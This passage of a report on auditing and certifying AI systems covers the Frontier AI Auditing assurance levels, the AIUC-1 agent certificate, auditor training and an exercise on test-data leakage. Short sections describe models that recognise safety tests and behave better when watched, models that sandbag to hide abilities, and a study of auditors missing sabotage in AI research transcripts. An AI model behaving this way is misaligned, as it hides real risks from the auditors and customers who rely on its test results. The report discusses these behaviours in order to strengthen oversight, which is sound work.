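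The review appeared in August 2026, but its database searches ended in November 2024, so it misses the recent growth in agents. It also excluded ISO and IEEE standards and drew mainly on academic databases, where commercial audits rarely appear. It is therefore better evidence about research on integration audits than about what certifiers now sell.

### Auditing the whole developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine developers as well as their models. The auditors would check the safety and security claims of companies whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. They would use confidential information and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI, and two work for the Artificial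 Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certificates for agents, so some of them would gain if auditing became more common.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The list does not include gaps in error rates between groups, so a lender would still need a separate fairness test.

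Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the risk. A developer may offer a well-behaved public chatbot while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The developer may also loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help cause harm when a program links many of its actions. Thieves who copy a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards.

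The auditors would therefore examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its decision-making. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that can't account for some of its computing may have trained a model it didn't disclose.

### What each level of assurance could support

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are rough estimates, and the claims are based on the proposal's own examples.

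| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; selected documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
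| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages, with continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records throughout the infrastructure, and inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

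A level such as AAL-3 describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. A buyer who sees the level in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. She would miss undisclosed models and dangerous abilities that only skilled testers can draw out. "No evidence" after three weeks is therefore a modest claim, because criminals can keep trying for much longer. At AAL-2, she checks whether staff follow the documents, but has to assume that the records she samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving her. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control and is meant to satisfy even a party that expects the company to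 cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They consider METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to have carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, but the two highest levels still needed technical research. Part of the difficulty is showing that the evidence is complete, since an employee could carry a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick.

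The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is more precise about how confident an auditor should be than about what a company has to achieve. They acknowledge that no sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI are generally accepted, so two auditors with identical access could apply different limits to the same risk.

### Whether auditors agree, and when a certificate downgrades

Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to measure whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also suggest that an oversight body have a second auditor repeat some audits. They report no measurements of agreement so far.

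A simple percentage of matching verdicts could make auditors look more consistent than they are. Suppose two auditors judge the same 100 company claims and each accepts 90. They could give the same verdict on 86 claims yet agree on only three of the ten that each rejects. If each had accepted 90 claims at random, they would have given the same verdict on about 82. An oversight body should therefore publish agreement on rejected claims separately.

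The proposal would also tie each certificate to stated conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor completed a review. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. They would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as these happen, and use automated monitoring for settings and outputs that can change daily.

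There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a review. Reviewing every new filter setting would leave auditors little time for anything else, but reviewing only large changes could let a series of small ones make the certificate wrong without a review.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

Companies that sell agents can already buy a certificate for them. AIUC launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The July 2026 edition has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It is attached to *Response to Consultation*, AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

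Six of them call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers look for vulnerability to attack, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's task, other high-risk answers the company has identified, invented facts and misuse of tools. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. An auditor would check that the agent can use only approved payment tools, within set limits, and that the company records each use. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. These checks provide much stronger evidence about a product than a management-system certificate does.

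*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the procedure from the viewpoint of Schellman, an accredited auditor that sells these audits. AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's controls and helps fix them, then runs the technical tests. The auditor then examines the evidence. Most applicants finish in four to eight weeks. According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, auditors review code, settings and logs, and the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certified vendor.

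The requirements for these tests set no maximum failure rate. A podcast description, zeno.fm's *AIUC-1*, describes the testing as pass-or-fail, so AIUC presumably uses a threshold, but a buyer can't find it in the standard. Even 3,000 prompts without a failure would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, and only for the kinds of attack tested.

The standard also lets the company define which changes need formal approval. Its examples include choosing a new model, removing a safeguard and any other change that moves test performance by 10%. Three changes that each reduced performance by 9% would individually fall below that 10% figure but together reduce performance by about 25%. The quarterly tests might reveal the decline, but customers could have used the worse version for weeks by then.

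### Who profits from the seal

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. Accredited auditors such as Schellman and BSI assess the vendor's controls, and the vendor chooses which auditor to hire. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC also helps vendors fix the gaps it finds, the kind of consulting that ISO/IEC 42006 forbids.

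AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. This gives them a stronger reason to be careful than an auditor who collects a fee and bears none of the losses. How much stronger depends on how many certified vendors buy the insurance and how much of each loss falls on AIUC. Neither is clear, and zeno.fm describes the insurance as tied to Lloyd's of London, so other insurers may carry part of the risk. Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim, such as an agent giving thousands of customers slightly wrong advice.

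Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to submit for audit and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to check that the audit covered the agent, tools and model versions they will use, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

BSI's marketing material, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, says the certificate helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC was more careful in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, where it said that a supplier's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could spread false confidence. AIUC-1 carries that risk too, because AIUC runs all of AIUC-1's technical tests.

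### When a model recognises the test

Test results are a good guide to a model's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported safety tests in which models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Such remarks give a certifier reason to check whether a model acts differently outside tests, though they don't prove that it does.

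Suppose an agent recognises a share r of the test cases and never fails on those. On the rest, it fails at the same rate f as in real use. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × f

If the agent pays a wrong refund in 1% of real cases and recognises 90% of the tests, the tester will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%. The agent would pass a limit of 0.5% while failing twice as often as the limit allows in real cases. Testing more cases of the same kind only makes the tester more certain of the wrong figure. If the agent recognises every test, she will find no failures.

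A model can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. An AAL-1 auditor might then truthfully report that she found no evidence that the model can help with cyberattacks, even though it can. Brundage and colleagues assign investigating sandbagging to AAL-2, where auditors can examine some of the model's internal calculations.

AIUC notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the steps the model actually took, so reading it is not enough to rule out that the model recognised a test. AIUC recommends relying on records of what an agent did, such as the tools it used and the results.

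Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by using realistic requests and the same instructions and tools as in real use. They should also compare test results with random checks of the agent's real work. If 2 of 2,000 test refunds are wrong but staff find 20 errors in 2,000 real ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may have recognized the test, or the test cases may have been easier, but in both cases the test result is a poor guide to real use.

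Data leakage can also inflate the results. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep test material or train on it without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also put unusual text in their tests to help detect later whether a developer trained a model on the material.

### The model, one use of it, or its developer

The best argument for assessing the model is that every company building on it benefits. A hundred vendors of refund agents can't each afford to look for dangerous abilities in the same model, and most lack access to the version without safeguards. The developer can give one auditor that access, and she can then report what the model can do if its safeguards fail. She can't conclude from this that it is suitable for paying refunds or summarising medical records. EU law makes a similar distinction, since the AI Act's conformity assessments apply to high-risk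 systems and not to general-purpose models as such.

A single deployed use has most of what a general-purpose model lacks: a limited domain, known tools and a clearer idea of a right answer. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) shows how a tester could begin. Specialists in American financial services described six uses of AI, including writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers used a language model to expand these into 107 test scenarios, and people reviewed the results at each of three stages. The scenarios specify the users, the intended benefits, the possible harms and the measures of success.

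Choong and colleagues prepared these scenarios for future evaluations, so how well the scenarios expose faults is still unknown. They are also not a random sample of a bank's work, so passing 100 of 107 would not mean that the assistant fails on 7% of real requests.

Of the three options, only auditing the developer covers unreleased models, stolen parameters and the decision to release an update. It is also the most expensive, and it provides little evidence of whether a customer has connected the model to the wrong database. A developer could pass at AAL-3 while one of its customers runs a badly designed refund agent.

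Only the deployed use is defined narrowly enough for a product certificate with a pass mark. For the model, a dated report of its abilities and the tests used would be more accurate than a seal. For the developer, an audit opinion that states its level of assurance would be more accurate. The vendor of a refund agent could use the report and the audit opinion as evidence, but the agent's own certificate should name the model version and lapse if that version changes. The vendor would therefore need a contract that requires the developer to give notice before replacing or withdrawing the model, and to allow time to test the replacement.

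## What auditors without machine-learning backgrounds are taught

To certify the refund agent, an auditor would have to read the vendor's contract with the model's developer, check which model version the agent runs on, and judge whether the tests support the claimed error rate. A lawyer could read the contract, and a quality manager could check the version. They may not have learned how to judge the tests, yet the main training programmes for AI auditors are open to people with these backgrounds.

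### Which tasks need which skills

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and predicts whether an experienced recruiter would invite the applicant to an interview. The company claims the software is right 94% of the time. Checking this claim takes three kinds of skill.

| Skill | What the auditor does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit training | Traces a claim to its evidence, questions the sample, compares the result with the requirement | Recounts the correct answers behind the 94% |
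| Statistics | Judges whether chance, a small sample or repeated testing could explain the result | Works out how low the true accuracy could plausibly be |
| Machine learning | Inspects the code, runs attacks, examines the model's internal calculations | Checks whether the code let the model see the test answers |

Ordinary audit training covers much of what these auditors need. An accountant can check a sales figure by tracing individual sales to invoices and payments, without knowing how to make the product. The *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) from BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms and trains auditors, lists seven ways of collecting evidence, including asking staff, recalculating a figure and repeating a procedure. For the hiring tool, the auditor could recalculate the score from the company's file of results, or watch an engineer run the software again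 on the same applications. Asking the developer whether the score is right provides much weaker evidence, because the developer may be mistaken.

Comparing a score with a pass mark can require statistics. An auditor who doesn't know this would approve both 94 correct answers out of 100 and 188 out of 200 against a 90% requirement, but the earlier calculation showed that only the second result is enough to pass.

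In their guide *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, the public audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom consider a general understanding of machine learning sufficient for a basic audit of a system's documentation. For a thorough audit that includes tests, they expect the auditor to understand common programming languages and use suitable software.

### What the courses contain

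BABL AI's programme has the most material on testing. Its five courses cover machine learning, risk and impact assessment, governance, the statistics of AI testing, and auditing. Students learn what training, validation and test data are for, how common performance metrics work, and how to compare test cases with the range of inputs the system will receive in use. They also learn to recognise basic Python code. Each course takes about 30 hours, according to BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certification Program*.

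BABL AI designed the statistics course so that non-technical auditors can talk to technical specialists and tell them what needs checking. Graduates are supposed to work under a more experienced auditor, and BABL AI says the courses don't cover everything they would need to audit unsupervised.

ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security specialists, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 33% of the exam covers governance and risk, 46% covers the operation of AI systems, and 21% covers audit techniques. Testing techniques are one of seven topics under operations. ISACA also lists 23 tasks that candidates should be able to do. Most involve evaluating a company's policies and programmes, such as those for managing incidents or controlling who can use a system. None of the tasks mentions keeping test cases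 out of the training data, though the topic on testing techniques may include it.

ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes its own audit criteria and trains people to apply them. Students take a foundation course and at least one specialised course. Its courses cover the EU AI Act, hiring tools, cybersecurity and accessibility for disabled people, among other topics. Each criterion has a yes-or-no answer, which should help two auditors reach the same verdict.

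ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) distinguishes criteria that a company "shall" meet from those it "should" meet. A company can satisfy a "should" criterion either by following it or by documenting why it accepted the risk of not following it, so a "yes" from the auditor can mean either. The auditor may therefore have to approve a decision she considers unwise, as she might under ISO/IEC 42001.

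People who want to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 usually take a lead-auditor course. PECB, a company that certifies professionals, runs a five-day one with the exam on the last day. The first day introduces AI management systems and the standard, and the next three cover how to prepare, conduct and close an audit. In its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, PECB expects candidates to know the difference between machine learning, deep learning and neural networks, and to be able to sample audit evidence. None of the competencies it lists for lead auditors concerns test data or the statistics of accuracy. This omission is defensible for auditors who only examine how a company is managed, but it leaves them unprepared to judge claims about a product.

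### Entry conditions and exams

The programmes also differ in whom they admit. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* lists the auditing and accounting qualifications it accepts, and the table compares its admission conditions with those of the other three programmes.

| Programme | Requirements besides the exam | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| BABL AI | The five courses, a practical project, a degree or equivalent, basic algebra, calculus and statistics | About 40 questions on case studies, some with short written answers |
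| ISACA | A recognised audit or accounting qualification, in most cases with a role in IT audit or advice | 90 multiple-choice questions |
| ForHumanity | The courses, with at least 70% on every quiz | A supervised, closed-book exam for each course |
| PECB, lead auditor | Five years of work, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of auditing | 80 multiple-choice questions |

TÜV Rheinland's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certification Program*, a listing for BABL AI's programme, says that applicants need basic maths and logic but no technical background. An ISACA brochure lists "some technical experience with AI systems" among the requirements for its credential, but ISACA's entry conditions for the same credential don't mention it. ForHumanity's 2023 manual required neither a degree nor an apprenticeship, though the organisation expected it might add them later.

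A candidate may need to know little about AI to pass PECB's exam. Of the 80 questions, 60 are about auditing, 12 are about the basic concepts of AI and its management, and eight are about the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The scheme lists only an overall pass mark of 70%, or 56 correct answers, so a candidate could get all 20 questions outside auditing wrong and still pass. However, the auditing questions probably assume some knowledge of the standard. The exam is also open book, according to *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor*, a page by the reseller Digicomp.

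Exams for the same job also vary. TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* describes a rival to PECB's exam, with 150 questions and a pass mark of 60%. People who pass PECB's exam receive different titles depending on their experience. According to a PECB brochure, a "provisional auditor" needs no experience, so a company hiring an auditor should ask for the exact title.

ISACA's exam can't involve much calculation, because ISACA forbids calculators. BABL AI's sample questions come closer to an auditor's work. They are about software that ranks applicants by how closely their CVs match a job description. In one question, the candidate calculates the ratio between selection rates of 30% for women and 40% for men, which is 0.75. In another, she describes a way the software could discriminate, the data she would need to test for it, and a metric.

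None of the ten published questions covers another weakness in the sample case. The developers tried several language models until human experts found that one model's rankings agreed with their own. If the company then reports this agreement as the test result, the figure is probably too high, because the developers used it to choose the model. A trainer could usefully add a question about this.

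### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

To carry out accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audits, auditors must meet the competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that issue the certificates. Passing an exam is not enough. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reprints the rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certification bodies seeking accreditation.

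Auditors need education or training equivalent to a university degree and four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, as well as at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten days or three audits. A data protection lawyer who has advised on AI for a year could therefore meet these requirements without ever having tested a model. Financial auditors who have never worked in IT or data protection would be ineligible, as would provisional auditors without experience.

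Under the standard, every auditor must understand general AI concepts, the stages in an AI system's life and the client's line of business. Somebody on the team must also know about machine learning, software development, data quality and bias, but it needn't be the same person for each. The standard allows this because one person may not have all these skills.

This arrangement depends on the people who review a company's application and choose its auditors. They must know the relevant law, the standard and general AI concepts, but unlike the auditors, they don't have to know about machine learning methods, data quality or bias. Someone with little understanding of image recognition could therefore decide whether the audit of the stadium software needs a specialist in it. As a safeguard, the person who reviews the audit report must have the same technical knowledge as the whole team, but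 that review happens after the auditors have left the client's offices.

Experience is also scarce. An audit team leader must normally have worked under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because the AI standard is new, certification bodies may count information security audits instead until the end of 2027.

The rules also require the certification body to ask, before the audit, whether the company will withhold anything relevant, such as source code or raw data. The certification body must then decide whether the auditors can do their job without it, which requires understanding what the missing code or data could have revealed. If the auditors need it, the audit can't go ahead until the company grants access.

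### A hiring tool with 940 correct answers

The following exercise uses invented figures and needs little more than a spreadsheet. A company tested its hiring tool on 1,000 applications, and the tool gave the right answer for 940. The certification scheme requires the company to show, with 95% confidence, that the tool is more than 90% accurate. Taken at face value, the result meets that requirement, since it would put the true accuracy above about 92.6%.

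The auditor has no background in machine learning. She asks four questions:

1. What counts as a right answer? The company gives her a file with one row per application, showing the tool's prediction and the recruiter's decision. She counts the matches and gets 940.
2. Where did the 1,000 applications come from? They are from the company's archive for 2024 and 2025.
3. What did the developers train the tool on? They used applications from 2023 and 2024, so both sets include applications from 2024.
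4. How does the company know that no application is in both sets? The lead developer replies that his team separated them. She asks for the application numbers in each set, compares the two lists, and finds 400 numbers on both.

She then sorts the file into two groups. The tool was right on all 400 applications it had seen in training and on 540 of the 600 it had not seen, which is 90%. The 94% is therefore a mixture:

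reported accuracy = s + (1 − s) × a = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94

Here s is the share of test cases that were also in the training data, and a is the tool's accuracy on unseen cases. The tool got all of the repeated cases right.

Luck can't explain the difference between the groups. If the tool were 90% accurate on the 400 repeated applications too, it would make about 40 mistakes on them. The chance of making none would be 0.9⁴⁰⁰, less than one in a billion billion. The tool has probably stored the answers or something close to them.

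The remaining result does not meet the requirement either. With 540 correct answers out of 600, the tool's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 88%. The tool would have needed at least 553 correct answers to show that its accuracy is above 90%. The auditor can tell without help that 540 out of 600 is no more than 90%, but she may need a statistician to calculate the 88% and the 553.

If a company refused to hand over the lists, perhaps to protect applicants' privacy, she could pick ten test applications at random and watch an engineer search for each in the training data. With 40% of the test cases repeated, the chance that all ten searches find nothing is about 0.6%. If only 2% were repeated, she would probably miss the problem, and would need to check about 140 applications to have a 95% chance of finding it. But an overlap of 2% would raise the score only from 90% to 90.2%, so a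 small sample is good at finding the overlaps that inflate the score most.

The only technical knowledge the auditor needed was that test cases must not be used in developing the model, a rule included in BABL AI's glossary. An auditor who didn't know this might have stopped after the first question, because the company's count of 940 was correct.

### When to call a specialist

Comparing application numbers finds only exact repeats. People who applied twice will have two numbers, but the auditor can look for them by name or email address. To find rewritten CVs, or similar ones that an agency submitted for many applicants, she needs someone who can write a program to measure how alike two texts are.

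An auditor should also ask when the company fills in each field of an application. Suppose the company's archive of past applications has a field for the interviewer's name, which stays empty unless the applicant gets an interview. A model that uses this field can predict the recruiter's decision almost perfectly in a test, but the field will be empty for every new applicant. A non-specialist can spot the field, and a programmer can then check whether the software uses it.

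The auditor can find out how many versions of the tool the developers tried on these 1,000 applications before choosing one, or how many groups of applicants they calculated results for, but needs a statistician to work out how much to adjust the score for this repeated testing.

Some leaks don't show up in the lists or the test file, such as when developers use the test cases to choose the model's inputs, so somebody has to read the code to find them. Attacking the tool also takes a specialist, for instance to hide words in a CV that the software reads but the recruiter can't see. And if the tool contains a general-purpose model from another company, the tool's maker may not know which texts that model was trained on.

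An auditor can often run a new test instead of searching for the fault. She could have the company run the unchanged tool on the next 600 applications as they arrive, and store its predictions where the recruiters can't see them. Once the recruiters have made their decisions, she compares them with the predictions. This prevents errors from repeated applications, fields filled in later and versions chosen because they happened to score well, and she can supervise it without reading any code. The company would still need a specialist to find out why the old score was too high or how the tool would respond to an attack, because the new test doesn't show either.

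### Whether the auditor must take the developer's word

*Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* describes ISACA's credential as one for professional auditors who already understand the audit process well. ISO/IEC 42006 similarly lets the members of a team divide the technical knowledge among them. Supporters of putting audit skills first can argue that a certifier can bring in a programmer for two days, but an auditor needs long practice to stay independent, keep proper records and doubt a plausible answer. The exercise supports them, since the auditor found the fault by refusing to accept the lead developer's assurance.

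The opposing view is that an auditor who can't test a system has to take its developer's word for how it works. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access an auditor may have: sending the system inputs and seeing its outputs, inspecting its parameters and internal calculations, and seeing the code, data, documents and internal test results. The auditor also needs the training to use this access, since a lawyer with no machine-learning background would learn nothing from a model's parameters even if the company gave her all of them.

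The exercise supports this view too, because both lists of application numbers came from the company. If the developers had trained an early version on other applications and left them off the list, the auditor's comparison would have missed them. A specialist could check the list against the computer's records of each training run, and look for test cases on which the model is unusually confident, which can be a sign that they were in its training data.

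An audit team can share a specialist's knowledge only if the other auditors know when to ask for it. Someone who has never heard of test data won't ask what the developers trained on, and the specialist may spend the whole audit on other questions. So every auditor who judges performance claims should learn the common ways a test can mislead and enough statistics to recognise a sample that is too small. BABL AI's courses include most of this, but PECB's list of competencies for lead auditors does not. A specialist should also help plan the audit, because that is when the team decides what to ask for.

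Even well-trained auditors will have to accept some of what the company tells them, so they should state in their report how they checked each important result. For the hiring tool, they could write that they recalculated the accuracy from the company's file and compared two lists the company supplied, but did not run the software themselves. A buyer who wanted more assurance would then know to ask for a test on new applications.

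## Whether training makes auditors more accurate

No published trial appears to have compared trained and untrained auditors on AI products with known faults. Training plausibly helps, since an auditor who has learned to ask what data the developers trained the tool on should be more likely to find the 400 repeated applications in the hiring tool's test. The best evidence on training comes from inspections of factories and restaurants.

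Training could help auditors find more faults, agree more often about the same product, or issue certificates that better predict which products will fail in use. One improvement doesn't guarantee another. For example, two auditors who know no statistics might both wrongly accept 94 correct answers out of 100 as proof of more than 90% accuracy. If one of them takes a statistics course, she will reject the product, and the pair will be more accurate but agree less.

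### What better-trained factory auditors recorded

Large brands hire auditors to check that their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the best-trained auditors went to the worst factories.

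The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Audits recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house course that the team's most highly trained member had taken, or about one more for every seven courses. The courses taught practical skills, such as detecting a manipulated payroll. Several other features of an audit were also associated with the number of violations recorded.

| Feature of the audit | Recorded violations |
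|---|---|
| One more in-house skills course | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year of service added fewer than the last. Having the supplier pay for the audit was linked to about as large a difference in recorded violations as four training courses.

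Neither graduate degrees nor training in the rules of a particular certification scheme made a clear difference. This suggests that a course on ISO/IEC 42001 should spend more time on practising detection than on the clauses of the standard, although failing to find an effect is only weak evidence that there is none. The link with skills courses may not be causal, since keen auditors may both take more courses and search harder. Short and colleagues couldn't rule out such unmeasured differences and called for randomised experiments.

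### Why a longer list of faults can be less accurate

Nobody knew how many violations each factory had, so the researchers couldn't count the ones auditors had missed or wrongly recorded. In the invented example below, a factory breaks the rules on 10 points and follows them on 40.

| Auditor | Real violations found | False alarms | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 8 |
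| Trained to detect violations | 6 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 10 |
| Trained to be suspicious | 6 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 18 |

The suspicious auditor records the most violations, but two-thirds of them are false. Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate the ability to tell faults from non-faults from a mere readiness to report them:

d′ = z(share of real faults found) − z(share of sound points reported as faults)

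Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The untrained auditor scores 1.0, the one trained to detect violations 1.5, and the suspicious one 0.8. Suspicion has made her worse than the untrained auditor at telling good from bad, even though she finds more real violations. A brand might still prefer her if missing a locked fire exit is much worse than a false alarm.

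A count of cited violations can also understate an auditor's skill. Research on government inspectors, reviewed by Short and colleagues, suggests that new inspectors tend to cite every violation they find, while experienced ones may notice a low-risk violation and choose not to cite it.

Experiments on scientific peer review have the same limitation. According to Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, they give clearer evidence that changing the system alters reviewers' behaviour than that it improves their judgement.

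### Inspectors who saw the same kitchen

The best experiment on agreement took place in the restaurants of King County, which includes Seattle. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) and the county health department randomly assigned half of the department's food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading inspections, and each scored the violations separately.

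The two inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, although they were looking at the same conditions. The department used the disagreements to choose topics for weekly training sessions and to write guidance. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had done alone. The programme led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations, and appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors.

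Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the factory study. But the paired visits, training sessions and guidance were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much the training contributed. It also doesn't prove that the inspectors became more accurate, because inspectors who had only become equally strict could have produced the same two results.

Without such a programme, inspectors can differ widely. Ho cites a study of 40 nuclear inspectors whose detection rates ranged from under 10% to over 60%. New York City assigned restaurant inspectors at random, yet some gave an average of 15 violation points and others 50, at a time when 28 points meant failure. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* reports that inspectors cite critical violations much more reliably than non-critical ones. A study of AI auditors should therefore give separate figures for serious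 and minor faults.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for matches that are due to luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two auditors in the earlier example gave the same verdict on 86 of 100 company claims, but chance alone would have produced about 82 matches. Their kappa is therefore only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

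### The analogy with financial auditing

Proposals for training AI auditors often take financial auditing as their model. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) say AI auditors must have standardised training and accreditation. All of them are affiliated with BABL AI, which sells such training. They warn that audit quality is likely to vary without standard practices.

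Research on financial auditors supports this analogy less than one might expect from the profession's long history. Short and colleagues reviewed studies of private auditors' performance and found that researchers had focused almost exclusively on conflicts of interest. They also cite experiments showing that cognitive biases affect financial auditors.

Managers of factory auditing firms told Short and colleagues that an auditor who returns to a factory can finish sooner, but teams with a returning auditor recorded fewer violations. Adding new colleagues may not solve this, since the researchers counted a team as returning if even one member had been there before. Someone auditing an AI product for the second time may know where the vendor keeps its training records, but may also be too ready to accept last year's explanation of them.

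### What studies of AI auditing have measured

Much of the research on AI auditors reports what people think of the work. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, which draws on the views of internal auditors, describes uneven readiness and a shortage of skills. Trainers can use such views to decide what to teach, but not to tell whether the teaching works. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), an interview study of 34 people in seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack ways of measuring success.

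Pilot audits are closer to practice. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, tried their procedure on machine-learning systems at two organisations, and Li and Goel (2024), in *Operationalizing AI Auditability Measures*, used a college admissions system as a case study. A pilot can show that a procedure is workable, but without a list of the product's real faults, nobody can tell what the auditors missed. Benbouzid and colleagues let auditors devise their own tests when the developers' tests are inadequate, and acknowledge that this makes audits harder to compare. Skilled auditors might therefore agree with each other less than unskilled auditors who follow the same checklist.

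Two studies have tested whether non-specialists can judge fairness, but neither tested the effect of training an auditor. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a fairness tool to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers and measured how well they understood its metrics and identified bias. They concluded that people can use such tools to find bias, but that the tools need built-in checks on users' understanding before anyone relies on them for higher-stakes decisions. In a pilot for *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (2025), people judged differences between groups from charts, and their judgements often matched the results of statistical tests.

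Software can help people find more faults without improving their judgement. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 auditors tried to provoke failures in a shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. Their average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. However, the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. An auditor who does this will repeat the AI's false alarms and miss the same faults.

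Auditing tools also need to be tested on cases where the answer is known. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues tested a bias-detection tool on a real system already known to treat students of different migration backgrounds unequally (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). The tool highlighted the disparity without using data on students' backgrounds. This is encouraging, but one success can't show how often the tool raises a false alarm on a fair system.

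The closest evidence on experience comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), in which auditors looked for sabotage in records of research projects. Their scores did not improve as they audited more records. Among 15 participants who described their background, experience in machine learning had no clear relationship with performance either. The sample was too small to show that experience doesn't help, and participants audited different records, some of which may have been harder.

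### How laboratories test one another

Testing laboratories have a routine way to check competence, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same material, such as water containing 10 micrograms of lead per litre. The laboratories measure it without knowing the answer, and the organiser scores each result:

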